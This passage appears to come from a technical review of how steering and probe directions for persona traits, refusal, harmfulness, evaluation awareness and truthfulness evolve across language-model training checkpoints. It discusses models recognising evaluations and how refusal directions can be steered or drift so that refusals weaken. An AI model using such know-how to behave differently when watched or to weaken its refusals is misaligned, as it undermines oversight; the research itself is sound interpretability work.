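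Cosines alone are useful for screening a long series of checkpoints because they need no test labels. A sudden drop below the noise floor shows which stage of training to examine more closely. Duan's repair procedure tries unlabelled alignment before anything that needs labels. Measurement can follow a similar order, starting with the frozen score on stored texts and moving on to refitting, new labels and the full grid only when that score falls or when the claim is about how the representation changed.

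## Directions followed through published training checkpoints

Moskvoretskii and colleagues did the most detailed study that uses published checkpoints to follow character-trait directions through training. They sampled 17 pretraining checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B between 4.2 billion and 6.1 trillion tokens, most of them early. They steered each checkpoint with its own persona vectors, then used the same vectors to steer later models, including the SFT, DPO and reinforcement-learning versions.

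### When persona vectors appear

The first two checkpoints produced no vectors, because the model could not yet write coherent text or could not express the traits. Vectors for the evil, sycophantic and impolite traits first appeared at 12.6 billion tokens, which the researchers report as 0.22% of pretraining. The model may have represented these traits earlier, since the method requires a model that can already write usable examples. A vector for the humorous trait followed at 21 billion tokens, but it hardly steered the model, and even at the end of pretraining it raised the judge's score by only 5 points out of 100.

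The other three vectors added between 10 and 17 points at 12.6 billion tokens. Their effects then fluctuated instead of growing steadily. For sycophancy, the gain was 7 points at 210 billion tokens, 42 at 415 billion and 14 at 3 trillion. Each test used only 20 prompts, with 10 continuations per prompt, so some of this variation is probably noise.

The researchers ran their random-vector and shuffled-label controls at five checkpoints, with three random seeds each. The real vectors had 3 to 10 times the effect of the controls, and the controls lowered sycophancy in 8 of 10 cases, so the trait labels mattered. But the source and target were the same checkpoint in all these controls, so they did not test transfer to the assistant.

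### Early vectors in the finished assistant

The table shows how many points the researchers added by steering the finished assistant with vectors from different stages of pretraining. Effects marked n.s. were not statistically significant.

| Trait | Earliest vector | 415 billion tokens | 3 trillion tokens | End of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | +0.09 | +2.07 | +4.79 | +11.30 |
| Sycophantic | +4.71 | +7.18 | +11.09 | +7.11 |
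| Impolite | +0.79 (n.s.) | +1.22 (n.s.) | +6.31 | +9.61 |
| Humorous | +0.20 (n.s.) | +0.19 (n.s.) | +1.31 | +1.15 |

Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that vectors from very early in pretraining still steer the assistant. This is fair for sycophancy, where the earliest vector had two thirds of the effect of the last one. The earliest evil vector had a statistically significant effect, but it changed the replies by only 0.09 points, which is too small to notice. No impolite vector had a significant effect until 3 trillion tokens, about halfway through pretraining.

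Even vectors from the end of pretraining steered the assistant less than its own vectors did. At the same layer and strength, the pretraining vectors added 11 points for evil and 7 for sycophancy, while the assistant's own vectors added 19 and 20. This comparison is rough because the prompt format may have differed between the two tests.

The steering effects fell most at DPO. The evil vector from the last pretraining checkpoint added 24 points after SFT, 13 after DPO and 11 after reinforcement learning. The effects of the impoliteness and humour vectors also roughly halved at DPO, while the effect of the sycophancy vector fell only from 10 points to 8.

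### How a vector with a cosine of 0.3 can still steer

The earliest vectors had a cosine of about 0.3 with the vector from the end of pretraining. The cosine then rose steadily, and most of the change in direction happened early. Steering with the earliest vectors therefore moves the activation about three times as far perpendicular to the final vector as along it. The movement along the final vector may still be enough to produce the trait, provided the perpendicular movement does not disrupt the text.

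On the finished assistant, an early vector had 66% of the final vector's effect for sycophancy, 8% for impoliteness and under 1% for evil. The figure would be 30% if only the part along the final vector mattered and its effect grew in proportion to its length. So either the perpendicular part matters too, or the effect is far from proportional.

One possibility, as in Venkatesh and Kurapath's argument, is that later layers largely ignore the perpendicular part. Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, express the effect of a small change $\Delta$ in an activation as approximately

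$$\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top G\,\Delta ,$$

where the matrix $G$ describes how strongly the rest of the network converts each direction into a change in its predictions. To test how selective networks are, they rebuilt activations from a limited set of components at eight checkpoints of each of seven models. When they chose components to preserve the predictions, the rebuilt activations missed about 96% of the variance, yet accuracy fell by only 0.8 percentage points. These are medians for predicting words, so they make the explanation plausible for persona vectors without confirming it.

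The perpendicular part may also produce the trait in a different form. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted three evil vectors, from descriptions, dialogues and stories, which had cosines below 0.5 with one another. They added 21.5, 18.8 and 25.5 points respectively on dialogue prompts, so the story vector had a larger effect there than the dialogue vector. The kind of evil also differed by vector, though the judge gives all of it high scores. Steering with the description vector produced more attacks on people who had challenged the character, while the dialogue vector produced more harm in the name of a moral ideal and very little sadism.

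If the old vector steers the later model successfully, it therefore overlaps with something in that model that can produce the trait. The later model's own vector may still point in a different direction and produce a different form of the trait.

Sampling noise, which tends to be larger at early checkpoints, may partly explain the low cosine. The researchers repeated the extraction with a second judge and obtained vectors with cosines of at least 0.93 to the originals, but this does not measure the noise at early checkpoints. If the noise there was large, the cosine between the true directions was higher than the measured 0.3, and the successful transfer is less surprising.

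### The replication on Apertus-8B

The researchers repeated the study on 15 checkpoints of Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with different training data. Its first available checkpoint comes at 210 billion tokens, 1.4% of pretraining, so they could not test whether vectors appear as early as in Olmo. All three traits in the table already had vectors at that checkpoint.

| Trait | Source of vector | Points added to final base model | Points added to assistant |
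|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | Earliest checkpoint | +2.78 (n.s.) | +2.58 |
| Evil | End of pretraining | +13.96 | +4.52 |
| Sycophantic | Earliest checkpoint | +16.07 | +3.54 (n.s.) |
| Sycophantic | End of pretraining | +26.25 | +29.78 |
| Impolite | Earliest checkpoint | +11.12 | +9.38 |
| Impolite | End of pretraining | +24.23 | +28.65 |

Evil vectors of all ages steered this assistant weakly. Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe those from before 13 trillion tokens as almost ineffective, but one of them, from 420 billion tokens, had the strongest effect, at 9 points. The two vectors from 13 trillion tokens onwards added fewer than 5 points each. The researchers steered twice as strongly with the earliest vectors ($c=0.6$) as with those from 2.9 trillion tokens onwards ($c=0.3$), so we cannot tell from these results how transfer changed with the vector's age.

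The early sycophancy direction remained useful through most of pretraining but lost much of its effect in post-training. On average, vectors from the first six checkpoints had 62% of the last vector's effect on the final base model, but only 22% on the assistant. Olmo's earliest sycophancy vector kept far more of its effect on the assistant, so this pattern may be specific to Apertus.

### Whether the label names one trait throughout

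The continuations used to build Olmo's evil vectors became more sadistic early in pretraining, and those used for its sycophancy vectors became less indirect. Other forms of the two traits changed less. Harm as a means to an end was common among the evil texts at every stage, while harm for an ideal and attacks in response to a challenge stayed rare. Emotional validation stayed rare among the sycophantic texts. The researchers attribute part of this stability to their prompts, which favour some forms of a trait over others.

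GPT-4.1's labels for the kinds of evil are approximate. They agreed fairly well with those of human raters, with an average F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.82, but the comparison included only six sadistic texts and two attacks after a challenge.

Most of the evil vector's turn probably came from noise or from changes in how the model encodes the texts, rather than from the changing mix of sadism and instrumental harm. Suppose the two had perpendicular directions of equal length. If the share of sadism rose from 20% to 50%, the combined vector would turn by 31 degrees. A cosine of 0.3 corresponds to 73 degrees, which would require the mix almost to reverse, but the mix was broadly stable.

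The sycophancy vector's name may not fit it early in training, when it could partly encode approval or good cheer. In one published example from the checkpoint at 21 billion tokens, the prompt asks what Alex would say about his manager's poor new process. The steered text says that Alex's clients were all happy and loved him, and the judge gave it 79 out of 100 for sycophancy. The text is cheerful, but Alex does not flatter anyone in it. One example is not enough to establish what the vector encodes.

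"Evil" and "sycophantic" therefore each cover a range of related behaviours rather than a fixed trait. To find out which of these behaviours persist, researchers could steer the assistant with vectors from each checkpoint and label the replies by the type of behaviour they show. Moskvoretskii and colleagues labelled steered replies when comparing prompt formats, but across checkpoints they labelled only the texts used to extract the vectors.

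### Harmfulness directions near initialization

Maruyama and Pace avoided the problem of changing texts by using the same prompts at each of their 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. They computed a mean-difference direction between harmful and harmless requests for each of seven categories, such as violence and privacy violation. Each category had 1,000 prompts for extraction and about 150 for testing. Even near initialization, the directions separated harmful from harmless test prompts with an AUROC above 0.9.

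A network with random weights cannot understand harm, so the researchers conclude that the score came mostly from vocabulary. Each token has its own random vector, nearly perpendicular to the others, so a direction can pick out words that occur more often in harmful prompts. To test this, they had a language model rewrite the test prompts with different words but the same meaning. AUROC at early checkpoints fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 in some categories but stayed near 1 for violence and privacy, so the rewriting had not removed every shortcut.

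They then tried other datasets. The scores looked most sensible when each harmful prompt had a harmless counterpart with the same sentence structure, starting near chance at initialization and rising during training. When the harmless versions were also paraphrased, high early scores returned, presumably because the probe could use sentence structure to tell the two groups apart. A steady AUROC of 0.95 across a whole training run may therefore reflect the dataset rather than what the model has learned. Testing the probe on an untrained checkpoint would help check this and takes little compute.

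The researchers also froze directions and applied them to other checkpoints. Directions from steps 1,000 and 10,000 worked throughout pretraining but got worse in post-training. Directions from about step 80,000 (roughly 335 billion tokens) onward also worked on the post-trained models. These tests used the original prompts, so shared vocabulary may have helped.

The cosines between checkpoints formed three blocks: early to middle pretraining, late pretraining, and post-training. The largest shift came between the base model and SFT. All seven categories followed nearly the same pattern, and the average activation on harmless prompts shifted at the same times. This suggests that much of the movement came from the whole representation changing, which would also have moved directions unrelated to harm.

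The direction appeared later in training when measured by steering than when measured by AUROC. Maruyama and Pace used directions from six checkpoints to steer the finished assistant, which normally refused 31% of a mixed set of prompts. The earliest directions made its output incoherent or, after scaling, failed to control refusal reliably. Directions from about step 100,000 onwards had modest, predictable effects, and those from post-training had much stronger ones. Steering towards harmfulness could make the assistant refuse nearly everything, while steering away from it reduced refusals only slightly. Refusal is an indirect measure because a model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it.

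### Why studies date steerability differently

She, Li and colleagues (2025) found very different timing in *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* They followed six emotions through the pretraining of CrystalCoder, another open model, and briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint on dialogue before testing it. Steering towards anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through pretraining, although the model could express anger earlier when prompted. Fear also became steerable relatively early, while sadness, surprise and disgust became steerable later and responded less.

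Differences in method may explain much of the gap between 68% and 0.22%. She and colleagues used the direction along which the differences between paired prompts varied most, which may be mostly noise early in training. They also multiplied every vector by 40 regardless of the size of the activations, which makes checkpoints hard to compare. Moskvoretskii and colleagues averaged over texts that already showed the trait and scaled their steering vectors to the activations. The two studies also used different models and traits, so their figures cannot be compared directly.

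Further results from the steering experiment by Ravulapalli and Chadha show how a poor choice of direction can make a model look unsteerable. Besides correcting Pythia-1.4B's mistakes by steering towards the answer their probe had read, they tried steering towards the known right answer:

| Training step | Corrected with the probe's answer | Corrected with the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 3% |
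| 8,000 | 19% | 80% |
| 143,000 | 64% | 89% |

At step 8,000, the model already responded well to steering in the right direction, but the probe seldom supplied that direction. Someone who saw only the probe's results would have concluded that the model became steerable much later than it did. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, steering towards the right answer improved from 46% to 87% after step 8,000, so that model's response to steering seems to have changed too.

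### Representations of being evaluated

Two studies of evaluation awareness followed Olmo 3 through post-training. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a direction from 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was told it was talking to a real user or an evaluator. They did this for the base, SFT, DPO and final reasoning models, at 7 and 32 billion parameters.

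The directions from the three post-trained stages had cosines of at least 0.998 with one another. Their cosines with the base model's direction were only about 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger. As with harmfulness, the big change came at SFT. Some of that change may reflect the input format, because the method reads the last token of the prompt, which differs in a chat format.

The effect of steering across training stages differed between the two model sizes. In the 7-billion-parameter model, steering made the model mention being tested more often at each later stage. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the effect was strongest in the base version, fell in the SFT and DPO versions, and rose again in the reasoning version. The study's summary that steering grew stronger at every stage therefore fits only the smaller model.

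The models' written output also changed while the direction stayed almost fixed. Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, gave 444 safety prompts to checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model and counted how often its written reasoning mentioned a possible test. The rate was about 1% at the end of pretraining, much higher during SFT, sharply lower after DPO, and about 1.5 times its starting level by the end of reinforcement learning. The fall after DPO could not have been predicted from the cosine of 0.998 between the SFT and DPO directions. Heidari and colleagues saw no such fall in the 32-billion-parameter model, but they used different prompts.

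### What finished runs cannot show about cause

The high rate after SFT may come from the training data. Bharadwaj and Kirk found that 21% of the SFT responses to a shared set of safety prompts mentioned a possible test. In the DPO data, the figure was 8% for preferred responses and 1.6% for rejected ones. The rate fell after DPO, even though the model learned to favour the preferred responses, which mentioned tests more often. The researchers suggest that the model learned from the lower overall level of these mentions in the DPO data, but nobody retrained it with the mentions removed to check.

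A published series also cannot separate the effect of one stage from the effects of earlier stages. If a direction changes after DPO, the cause may be DPO itself or the way it acts on a model that SFT has already altered. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trains models along five paths: SFT alone, SFT followed by either DPO or a form of reinforcement learning, and SFT followed by both in either order. Comparing the two orders shows whether DPO has the same effect on different starting points. The Olmo checkpoints don't allow this comparison because the developers published only one order.

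Seventeen checkpoints show the history of one run in more detail than a few would, but they do not show whether a run with a different random seed would have developed the same way. Training stages also tend to change several things at once, such as the data and the learning rate.

The same limit applies to the claim by Moskvoretskii and colleagues that post-training inherits persona directions instead of rebuilding them. Transfer of the late vectors is consistent with inheritance, but also with post-training weakening the old direction and then building a similar one, because the surrounding representation and many of the texts stayed similar. The researchers propose intervening on harmful traits early in pretraining, but their results do not show that the effect would last. To test this, a developer could train two copies from the same early checkpoint, suppress the evil direction in one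 for a while, and continue both on identical data. If the direction returned in the treated copy, that would show that the early direction was not necessary for the later one to form.

Such an experiment would still not show whether the unmodified model relies on the direction when it writes. Ravulapalli and Chadha say of their own results that steering can change an answer even if the model normally reaches its answers another way.

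## Steering and refusal directions before and after post-training

Persona vectors from pretraining can steer a post-trained assistant, but results for other directions are mixed. Truthfulness directions barely change during post-training. For refusal, one study found that base models' activations already vary along the chat model's refusal direction, while another found that a base model's own refusal direction differs from the chat model's and steers chat models poorly.

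When a steering vector from an earlier checkpoint has little effect on a later one, either the direction has changed or the vector is added too weakly. Testing several strengths can separate these explanations, but few transfer studies do this. Suppose that adding the vector at 10% of the activation norm was enough before post-training, and that only its component along the new direction matters. If the cosine similarity between the old and new directions is 0.8, the same effect now requires 12.5%. If the similarity is 0.1, the added vector would have to be as long as the activation itself, which would probably ruin the generated text.

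### Two findings about refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, computed a chat model's refusal direction as the difference between its mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts through four chat models and the corresponding base models, and measured the cosine between each activation and the chat model's direction. Harmful prompts had higher cosines than harmless ones in the base models as well as the chat models. They concluded that the representation exists before safety training, and that the model learns to use it for refusal during that training.

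Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, also extracted a refusal direction from the base model. In Llama-3.1-8B, this direction had very low cosine similarity with the directions from two post-trained models, Meta's Instruct model and a model that another team trained from the same base using only supervised fine-tuning. Adding the base model's direction made the Instruct model refuse only 8% of harmless prompts, whereas adding its own direction made it refuse all of them.

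These results are compatible, because a direction can separate two classes well even at a large angle to their mean difference. Suppose the base model's mean difference has length 10 and a cosine of 0.2 with the chat model's direction. The base model's harmful and harmless means are then 2 apart along the chat model's direction. If each class has a standard deviation of 0.5 along that direction, the means are four standard deviations apart and the AUROC is 0.998, although the two directions are 78 degrees apart.

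Arditi and colleagues used the chat model's refusal direction to read the base model's activations, while Du, Li and colleagues used the base model's direction to steer chat models. Earlier work cited by Du, Li and colleagues steered base models with chat models' refusal directions, so transfer from chat to base can also work for steering.

The two studies also used different prompts. Arditi and colleagues took harmful requests from four datasets, and Du, Li and colleagues from one, AdvBench. Arditi and colleagues gave the base models bare requests and gave the chat models the same requests preceded by the opening of the chat format. Du, Li and colleagues wrote a user-and-assistant template for each base model and used the official chat formats for the others. In Llama, they also chose the token separately for each model: the fourth from the end in the base model, the second from the end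 in the fine-tuned one and the last in the Instruct model. In the base template, the fourth token from the end falls at or near the end of the request, before the word "Assistant". They therefore computed the low cosine from activations at different points in differently formatted texts. Noël's experiments showed that rewording the prompts alone can rotate a direction by a large angle.

Finally, the studies differ on whether base models refuse harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues assumed that they do not, but the Llama base model refused 21% of harmful prompts with Du, Li and colleagues' template. The rate depends heavily on the prompt. According to a comment on *Base LLMs refuse too*, the base model Pythia 12B refused 13% of harmful requests in a plain user-and-assistant template. It refused all of them when the prompt began by describing a helpful and polite assistant, though often by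 claiming it lacked the ability to help.

A base model that seldom refuses should yield a direction that mostly reflects harmful content, with only a small refusal component. But this alone would not produce a very low cosine. Suppose both models encode harmfulness along $H$ and refusal along a perpendicular direction $R$, and the refusal component is proportional to the difference in refusal rate between harmful and harmless prompts. For the Llama base and Instruct models, the two vectors would be

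$$H+0.20R\qquad\text{and}\qquad H+0.98R .$$

Whatever the relative lengths of $H$ and $R$, these vectors are at most 41 degrees apart, so their cosine is at least 0.75. The rest of the difference must come from the format, the token position, sampling noise or a real change in encoding. A researcher could find out which by giving both models identical text and extracting both directions at the same token.

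### Whether the refusal vector was too weak

Du, Li and colleagues added each vector at its original length, without scaling it to the activations of the model they were steering. A base vector could therefore fail simply because it was too short. They also ran a test on harmful prompts whose result depends only on the vector's direction, not its length. The table gives the size of the change in refusal rate, in percentage points, on 100 prompts per test:

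| Model steered | Added to harmless prompts: own vector | Added to harmless prompts: base vector | Direction-only test: own vector | Direction-only test: base vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned only | 99 | 84 | 20 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | 100 | 8 | 97 | 3 |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B chat | 65 | 24 | 81 | 72 |
| Gemma-2-9B chat | 73 | 7 | 98 | 11 |

In Llama Instruct and Gemma, the base vector did badly on both tests, so a lack of strength cannot fully explain the poor results. The base model's direction was a poor one for these chat models, whether because training changed the encoding or because the format differed.

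Qwen is different because its base vector had almost 90% of the effect of the chat model's own vector in the direction-only test, but little more than a third when added. Probably the direction survived post-training but the vector was too short for the chat model. Du, Li and colleagues count Qwen as another case of limited transfer, which seems too pessimistic. However, the two tests measure somewhat different things. Repeating the addition with a longer vector would test whether length explains the gap.

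The fine-tuned Llama model shows the reverse pattern. The base vector raised its refusals of harmless prompts by 84 points, compared with 58 in the base model, but had no effect in the direction-only test. The researchers suggest that this model is generally easy to push into refusing. If so, a random vector of the same length might also produce many refusals, and the 84-point increase would be weak evidence that the direction transferred.

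The fine-tuned model's vector made the Instruct model refuse 98% of harmless prompts, and in the direction-only test it had about two thirds of the effect of the Instruct model's own vector. Meta did not train its Instruct model from this fine-tuned model, although Du, Li and colleagues treat the fine-tuned model as an intermediate stage and suggest that DPO later reduced the tendency to refuse. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about DPO's effect, but it does show that two separate post-training efforts on the same base model can produce interchangeable refusal directions.

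### Truthfulness

Du, Li and colleagues found much better transfer for truthfulness. They took the mean difference between true and false statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France," from five datasets and tested it on a sixth. They used the vector both as a probe and for steering the model's answer between "TRUE" and "FALSE". A steering effect of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model becomes certain of the opposite answer. For Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, they found:

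| Test statements | Probe accuracy, own vector | Probe accuracy, base vector | Steering effect, own vector | Steering effect, base vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 94.7% | 95.9% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish translations | 95.2% | 98.9% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors' home countries | 88.7% | 92.2% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Classes of animals | 98.8% | 96.5% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Chemical symbols | 96.2% | 95.1% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
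| Scientific facts | 82.5% | 80.9% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The base vector worked as well as the Instruct model's own, and slightly better in several cases. In the fine-tuned Llama model, the base vector's steering effect was 0.01 to 0.02 higher than that of the model's own vector on every dataset. The result held for Mistral-7B Instruct too, where the probes' accuracies differed by at most 4.7 points and the steering effects by at most 0.02. The researchers left the fine-tuned Mistral model out of this comparison because it performed at chance on the statements.

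Here the strength carried over along with the direction. The researchers added the base vector at its original length, and most effects were far enough below 1 that a much weaker push would have lowered the score. The agreement between direction and strength also fits Sturgeon and colleagues' finding that truth probes hardly changed direction during fine-tuning.

The contrast with refusal may come partly from how the tests were designed. In the truthfulness steering tests, Du, Li and colleagues put the same four worked examples before each statement, which showed the base model the task and led it to answer in the same format as the others. They also used the same layer and token position for every Llama model. The refusal tests used a common layer, but had no worked examples, matched answer format or common token position. Transfer might look better in a refusal test with matched formats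 and worse in a truthfulness test in free conversation. Steering between two fixed answers is also an easy task, because a vector could succeed by making the word "TRUE" more likely without changing what the model represents as true.

### Drift during instruction tuning

Refusal directions keep moving when developers fine-tune a chat model further. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained LoRA adapters on chat versions of LLaMA 2 7B, LLaMA 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They trained for ten epochs on 6,659 reasoning problems and 10,000 general dialogues, all harmless. During training, they re-extracted the refusal direction at every layer and computed its cosine with the original.

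The direction shifted most in the first epoch, then drifted gradually and changed only mildly over the last five epochs. Du, Fan and colleagues suggest that the model's high initial error leads to large weight updates at the start. The drift grew with depth in both LLaMA models, while in Qwen2 it was strongest in the middle layers but also strong in the deeper ones. A developer who checks only one layer could therefore reach a different conclusion about each model.

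Larger activations cannot explain the drift, because cosine similarity ignores vector length. But cosine similarity does not establish whether the original vector would still steer the tuned model, or how strongly it would have to be applied. An old probe may also still work despite the drift, since Duan's frozen refusal probes stayed fairly accurate after LoRA training.

The models also refused harmful requests less often after this training, and Du, Fan and colleagues argue that the drift is one of the causes. The lower refusal rate could also be partly causing the drift. If a model refuses fewer harmful prompts, the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless prompts contains less of the refusal component and points more towards harmfulness, even if the model encodes refusal and harmfulness exactly as before.

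Du, Fan and colleagues tested their explanation with a penalty that keeps each activation's projection onto the original direction close to its starting value. The penalty reduced the drift in all three models. It also preserved more refusals, though the size of this effect varied widely between models. A light penalty throughout training lowered the share of adversarial harmful prompts that the model answered from 61% to 29% in LLaMA 2, but only from 71% to 63% in LLaMA 3. The penalty restrains the activations on every training text, not just the angle of the direction, so the improvement is only indirect evidence that the change in angle itself weakens refusal.

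### Different training methods from the same base model

Du, Fan and colleagues used one training method, while Nguyen and colleagues compared three on the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. One was ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Another added reasoning, written before the answer, about whether each request was safe. The third, ORPO, trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

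Each method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's direction and from those of the other two methods. In all three models, the directions from fine-tuning and ORPO were closer to each other than either was to the direction from training with reasoning. In Gemma, all three directions came closer together in layers 13 to 21, but the cosine between the fine-tuning and ORPO directions then fell from 0.8 to 0.72 in the late layers. In Qwen, only the fine-tuning and ORPO directions came closer together in the middle layers. The directions converged least in Llama.

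These Gemma cosines are below the roughly 0.96 that Joad and colleagues found between repeated samples from Gemma, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain them. But the training method may not be the only cause. Fine-tuning used 20,000 prompts and ORPO used 11,179, because ORPO needs a rejected response for each prompt. The reasoning-trained Gemma and Qwen models also write out their reasoning before they answer, so the end of the prompt no longer comes just before a refusal. The researchers turned on Qwen's thinking mode for reasoning training and turned it off for the other two methods, so the format also differs.

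Nguyen and colleagues compared the strength of the directions by dividing each mean difference by the average activation norm at its layer. After fine-tuning and ORPO, this normalized size peaked in the middle layers, at layers 22 to 27 in Llama and 22 to 30 in Qwen. After training with reasoning, it rose gradually through the network without a sharp peak. A vector from layer 25 could therefore be long relative to the activations in one checkpoint and short in another, even if it pointed the same way in both.

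Nguyen and colleagues steered each checkpoint only with its own direction, so their results do not show how well a vector from a model trained with one method would work in a model trained with another. The vector from the fine-tuned Llama model steered Meta's Instruct model, so separately trained models can have more compatible directions than their training histories suggest.

### Reasoning vectors in sibling models

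Researchers can also train a steering vector directly instead of computing it from averages over contrasting texts. The model's weights stay fixed, and reinforcement learning adjusts one vector at each layer to raise the model's score on problems with checkable answers. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025) found that such vectors could match the accuracy of full fine-tuning on mathematics problems in four base models, and sometimes exceeded it.

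Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, then moved the vectors between models of one family: a base model, its instruction-tuned version and, for Qwen, a version specialised in mathematics. They measured the share of the benefit that survived,

$$g=\frac{s_{\text{donor}}-s_0}{s_{\text{own}}-s_0},$$

where $s_0$ is the receiving model's score without vectors, $s_{\text{own}}$ its score with its own vectors, and $s_{\text{donor}}$ its score with the other model's. A value of 1 means full transfer, and a negative value means that the vectors did harm.

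| Family | Base to instruct | Instruct to base | Base to maths | Maths to base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.74 | 0.28 | – | – |

In every family, the base model's vectors worked better in the instruction-tuned model than the instruction-tuned model's vectors did in the base model. Refusal vectors seem to show the opposite pattern, with those from the base model transferring less well. The comparison is loose because $g$ depends on how much the receiving model gains from its own vectors. If a model gains only two points from its own vectors and one point from transferred ones, $g$ is 0.5.

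The researchers inserted the vectors without rescaling them, so a value of 0.94 means that both direction and strength suited the receiving model. The intermediate values could reflect a partly changed direction, the wrong strength, or both. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen family, vectors from the mathematics model gave −0.34 in the instruction-tuned model. Vectors that were only too weak should have helped a little, so either they were too strong or some of the directions had a different effect in that model. A mismatch at one layer could also have disrupted the vectors at other layers, because the researchers trained them together.

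Some of the transfer may have little to do with reasoning. Sinii and colleagues also trained single-layer vectors and found that the one at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B mainly made the model begin its answer with "To". Adding that word to the prompt gave about three quarters of the same benefit. Such a vector could work in any sibling model that represents the word similarly at its output. In the middle layers, the direction does matter for this task, since new vectors trained to be perpendicular to the originals did not work as well.

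### A bias direction that stopped steering

Liu and Sreedhar (2026), in *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, compared cognitive biases in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a related model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. One such bias is ignoring how common something is when judging its probability. Their benchmark had 470 questions across 11 categories of bias, and each question had a tempting wrong answer. The Instruct model chose the tempting answer 33.2% of the time and the distilled model 25.5%.

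They steered by adding a linear probe's direction, taken from before the model starts its answer, throughout generation. On the three categories where the models were most vulnerable, changing the coefficient from +5 to −5 steadily raised the Instruct model's rate of tempting answers from 31% to 69%. In the distilled model, the same procedure at four candidate layers never moved the rate by more than 5 points, and the rate did not rise or fall consistently with the coefficient. A probe could still read the bias from the distilled model's activations.

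The distilled model still often made errors in two of the vulnerable categories, so a lack of errors to change cannot fully explain the result. Weak steering could explain it, because Liu and Sreedhar did not calibrate the coefficients to each model's activations. In another check, they steered only around the final answer and found no effect on behaviour, but the steering also barely changed the model's predictions on the prompt, so this check was a poor test of the direction.

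Long reasoning is another possible explanation. The distilled model writes many steps between the prompt and its answer, and Liu and Sreedhar found that the separation between biased and unbiased cases changes during the reasoning. A direction that separates these cases at the start may therefore no longer do so when the model reaches its answer. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could first increase the steering strength until it disrupts neutral text as much as it does in the Instruct model. If the bias still did not change, they could then try directions extracted at different points in the reasoning.

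## Sparse-autoencoder features across checkpoints

The directions discussed so far come from contrasts that researchers chose, such as harmful versus harmless prompts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns thousands of directions, called features, from unlabelled text, and researchers then name each one based on the texts that activate it. If an SAE trained on one checkpoint still worked on later ones, a developer could track thousands of named features through training without collecting labels for each.

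### Two tests of transfer

A common type of SAE computes

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}} .$$

Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ detects one feature in the activation $x$. TopK keeps the $k$ largest results and sets the rest to zero. The reconstruction $\hat x$ is a sum of columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, one for each feature that fired, weighted by the strengths in $z$. Training minimises $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2$. Many older SAEs use an L1 penalty instead of a fixed $k$. The penalty is proportional to the sum of the strengths and pushes most of them to zero.

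One test of transfer is how well the old SAE reconstructs the new checkpoint's activations. The usual measure is the fraction of variance unexplained,

$$\text{FVU}=\frac{\sum_i\lVert x_i-\hat x_i\rVert^2}{\sum_i\lVert x_i-\bar x\rVert^2}.$$

Researchers also replace the activation with $\hat x$ during a run and record how much the model's prediction loss rises.

The other test is whether a feature still fires on the same content. The researcher runs the same text through both checkpoints and correlates the feature's activations in one checkpoint with its activations in the other, token by token.

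An SAE can reconstruct a new checkpoint's activations accurately even when its features fire on different concepts than before. Suppose it has a flattery feature along (1, 0) and a politeness feature along (0, 1). The old checkpoint places flattering text at (3, 0) and the new one places it at (0, 3). The SAE reconstructs both activations perfectly, but at the new checkpoint the politeness feature fires on flattering text and the flattery feature does not.

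*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) pruned Gemma 3 1B by deleting the smallest half of its weights, then applied an SAE trained on the intact model. Unexplained variance rose only from 1.1% to 7.7%, but the average number of active features per token fell from 11.4 to 4.5. At least six in ten of the features that had fired on a typical token no longer did.

Conversely, if training adds the same vector to every activation, reconstruction can fail badly even though any feature whose detecting direction is perpendicular to that vector fires exactly as before.

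### The 2024 result for chat models

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, trained one SAE on each base model and one on its chat version, then tried both on the chat model. The table gives prediction losses on web text, where lower is better:

| Chat model | Loss without SAE | Loss with base SAE | Loss with chat SAE | Variance explained, base SAE | Variance explained, chat SAE |
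|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1.70 | 1.80 | 1.78 | 60.9% | 69.2% |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | 2.99 | 3.23 | 3.42 | 59.2% | 76.1% |
| Gemma v1 2B | 3.13 | 10.12 | 3.19 | −1,499% | 79.1% |

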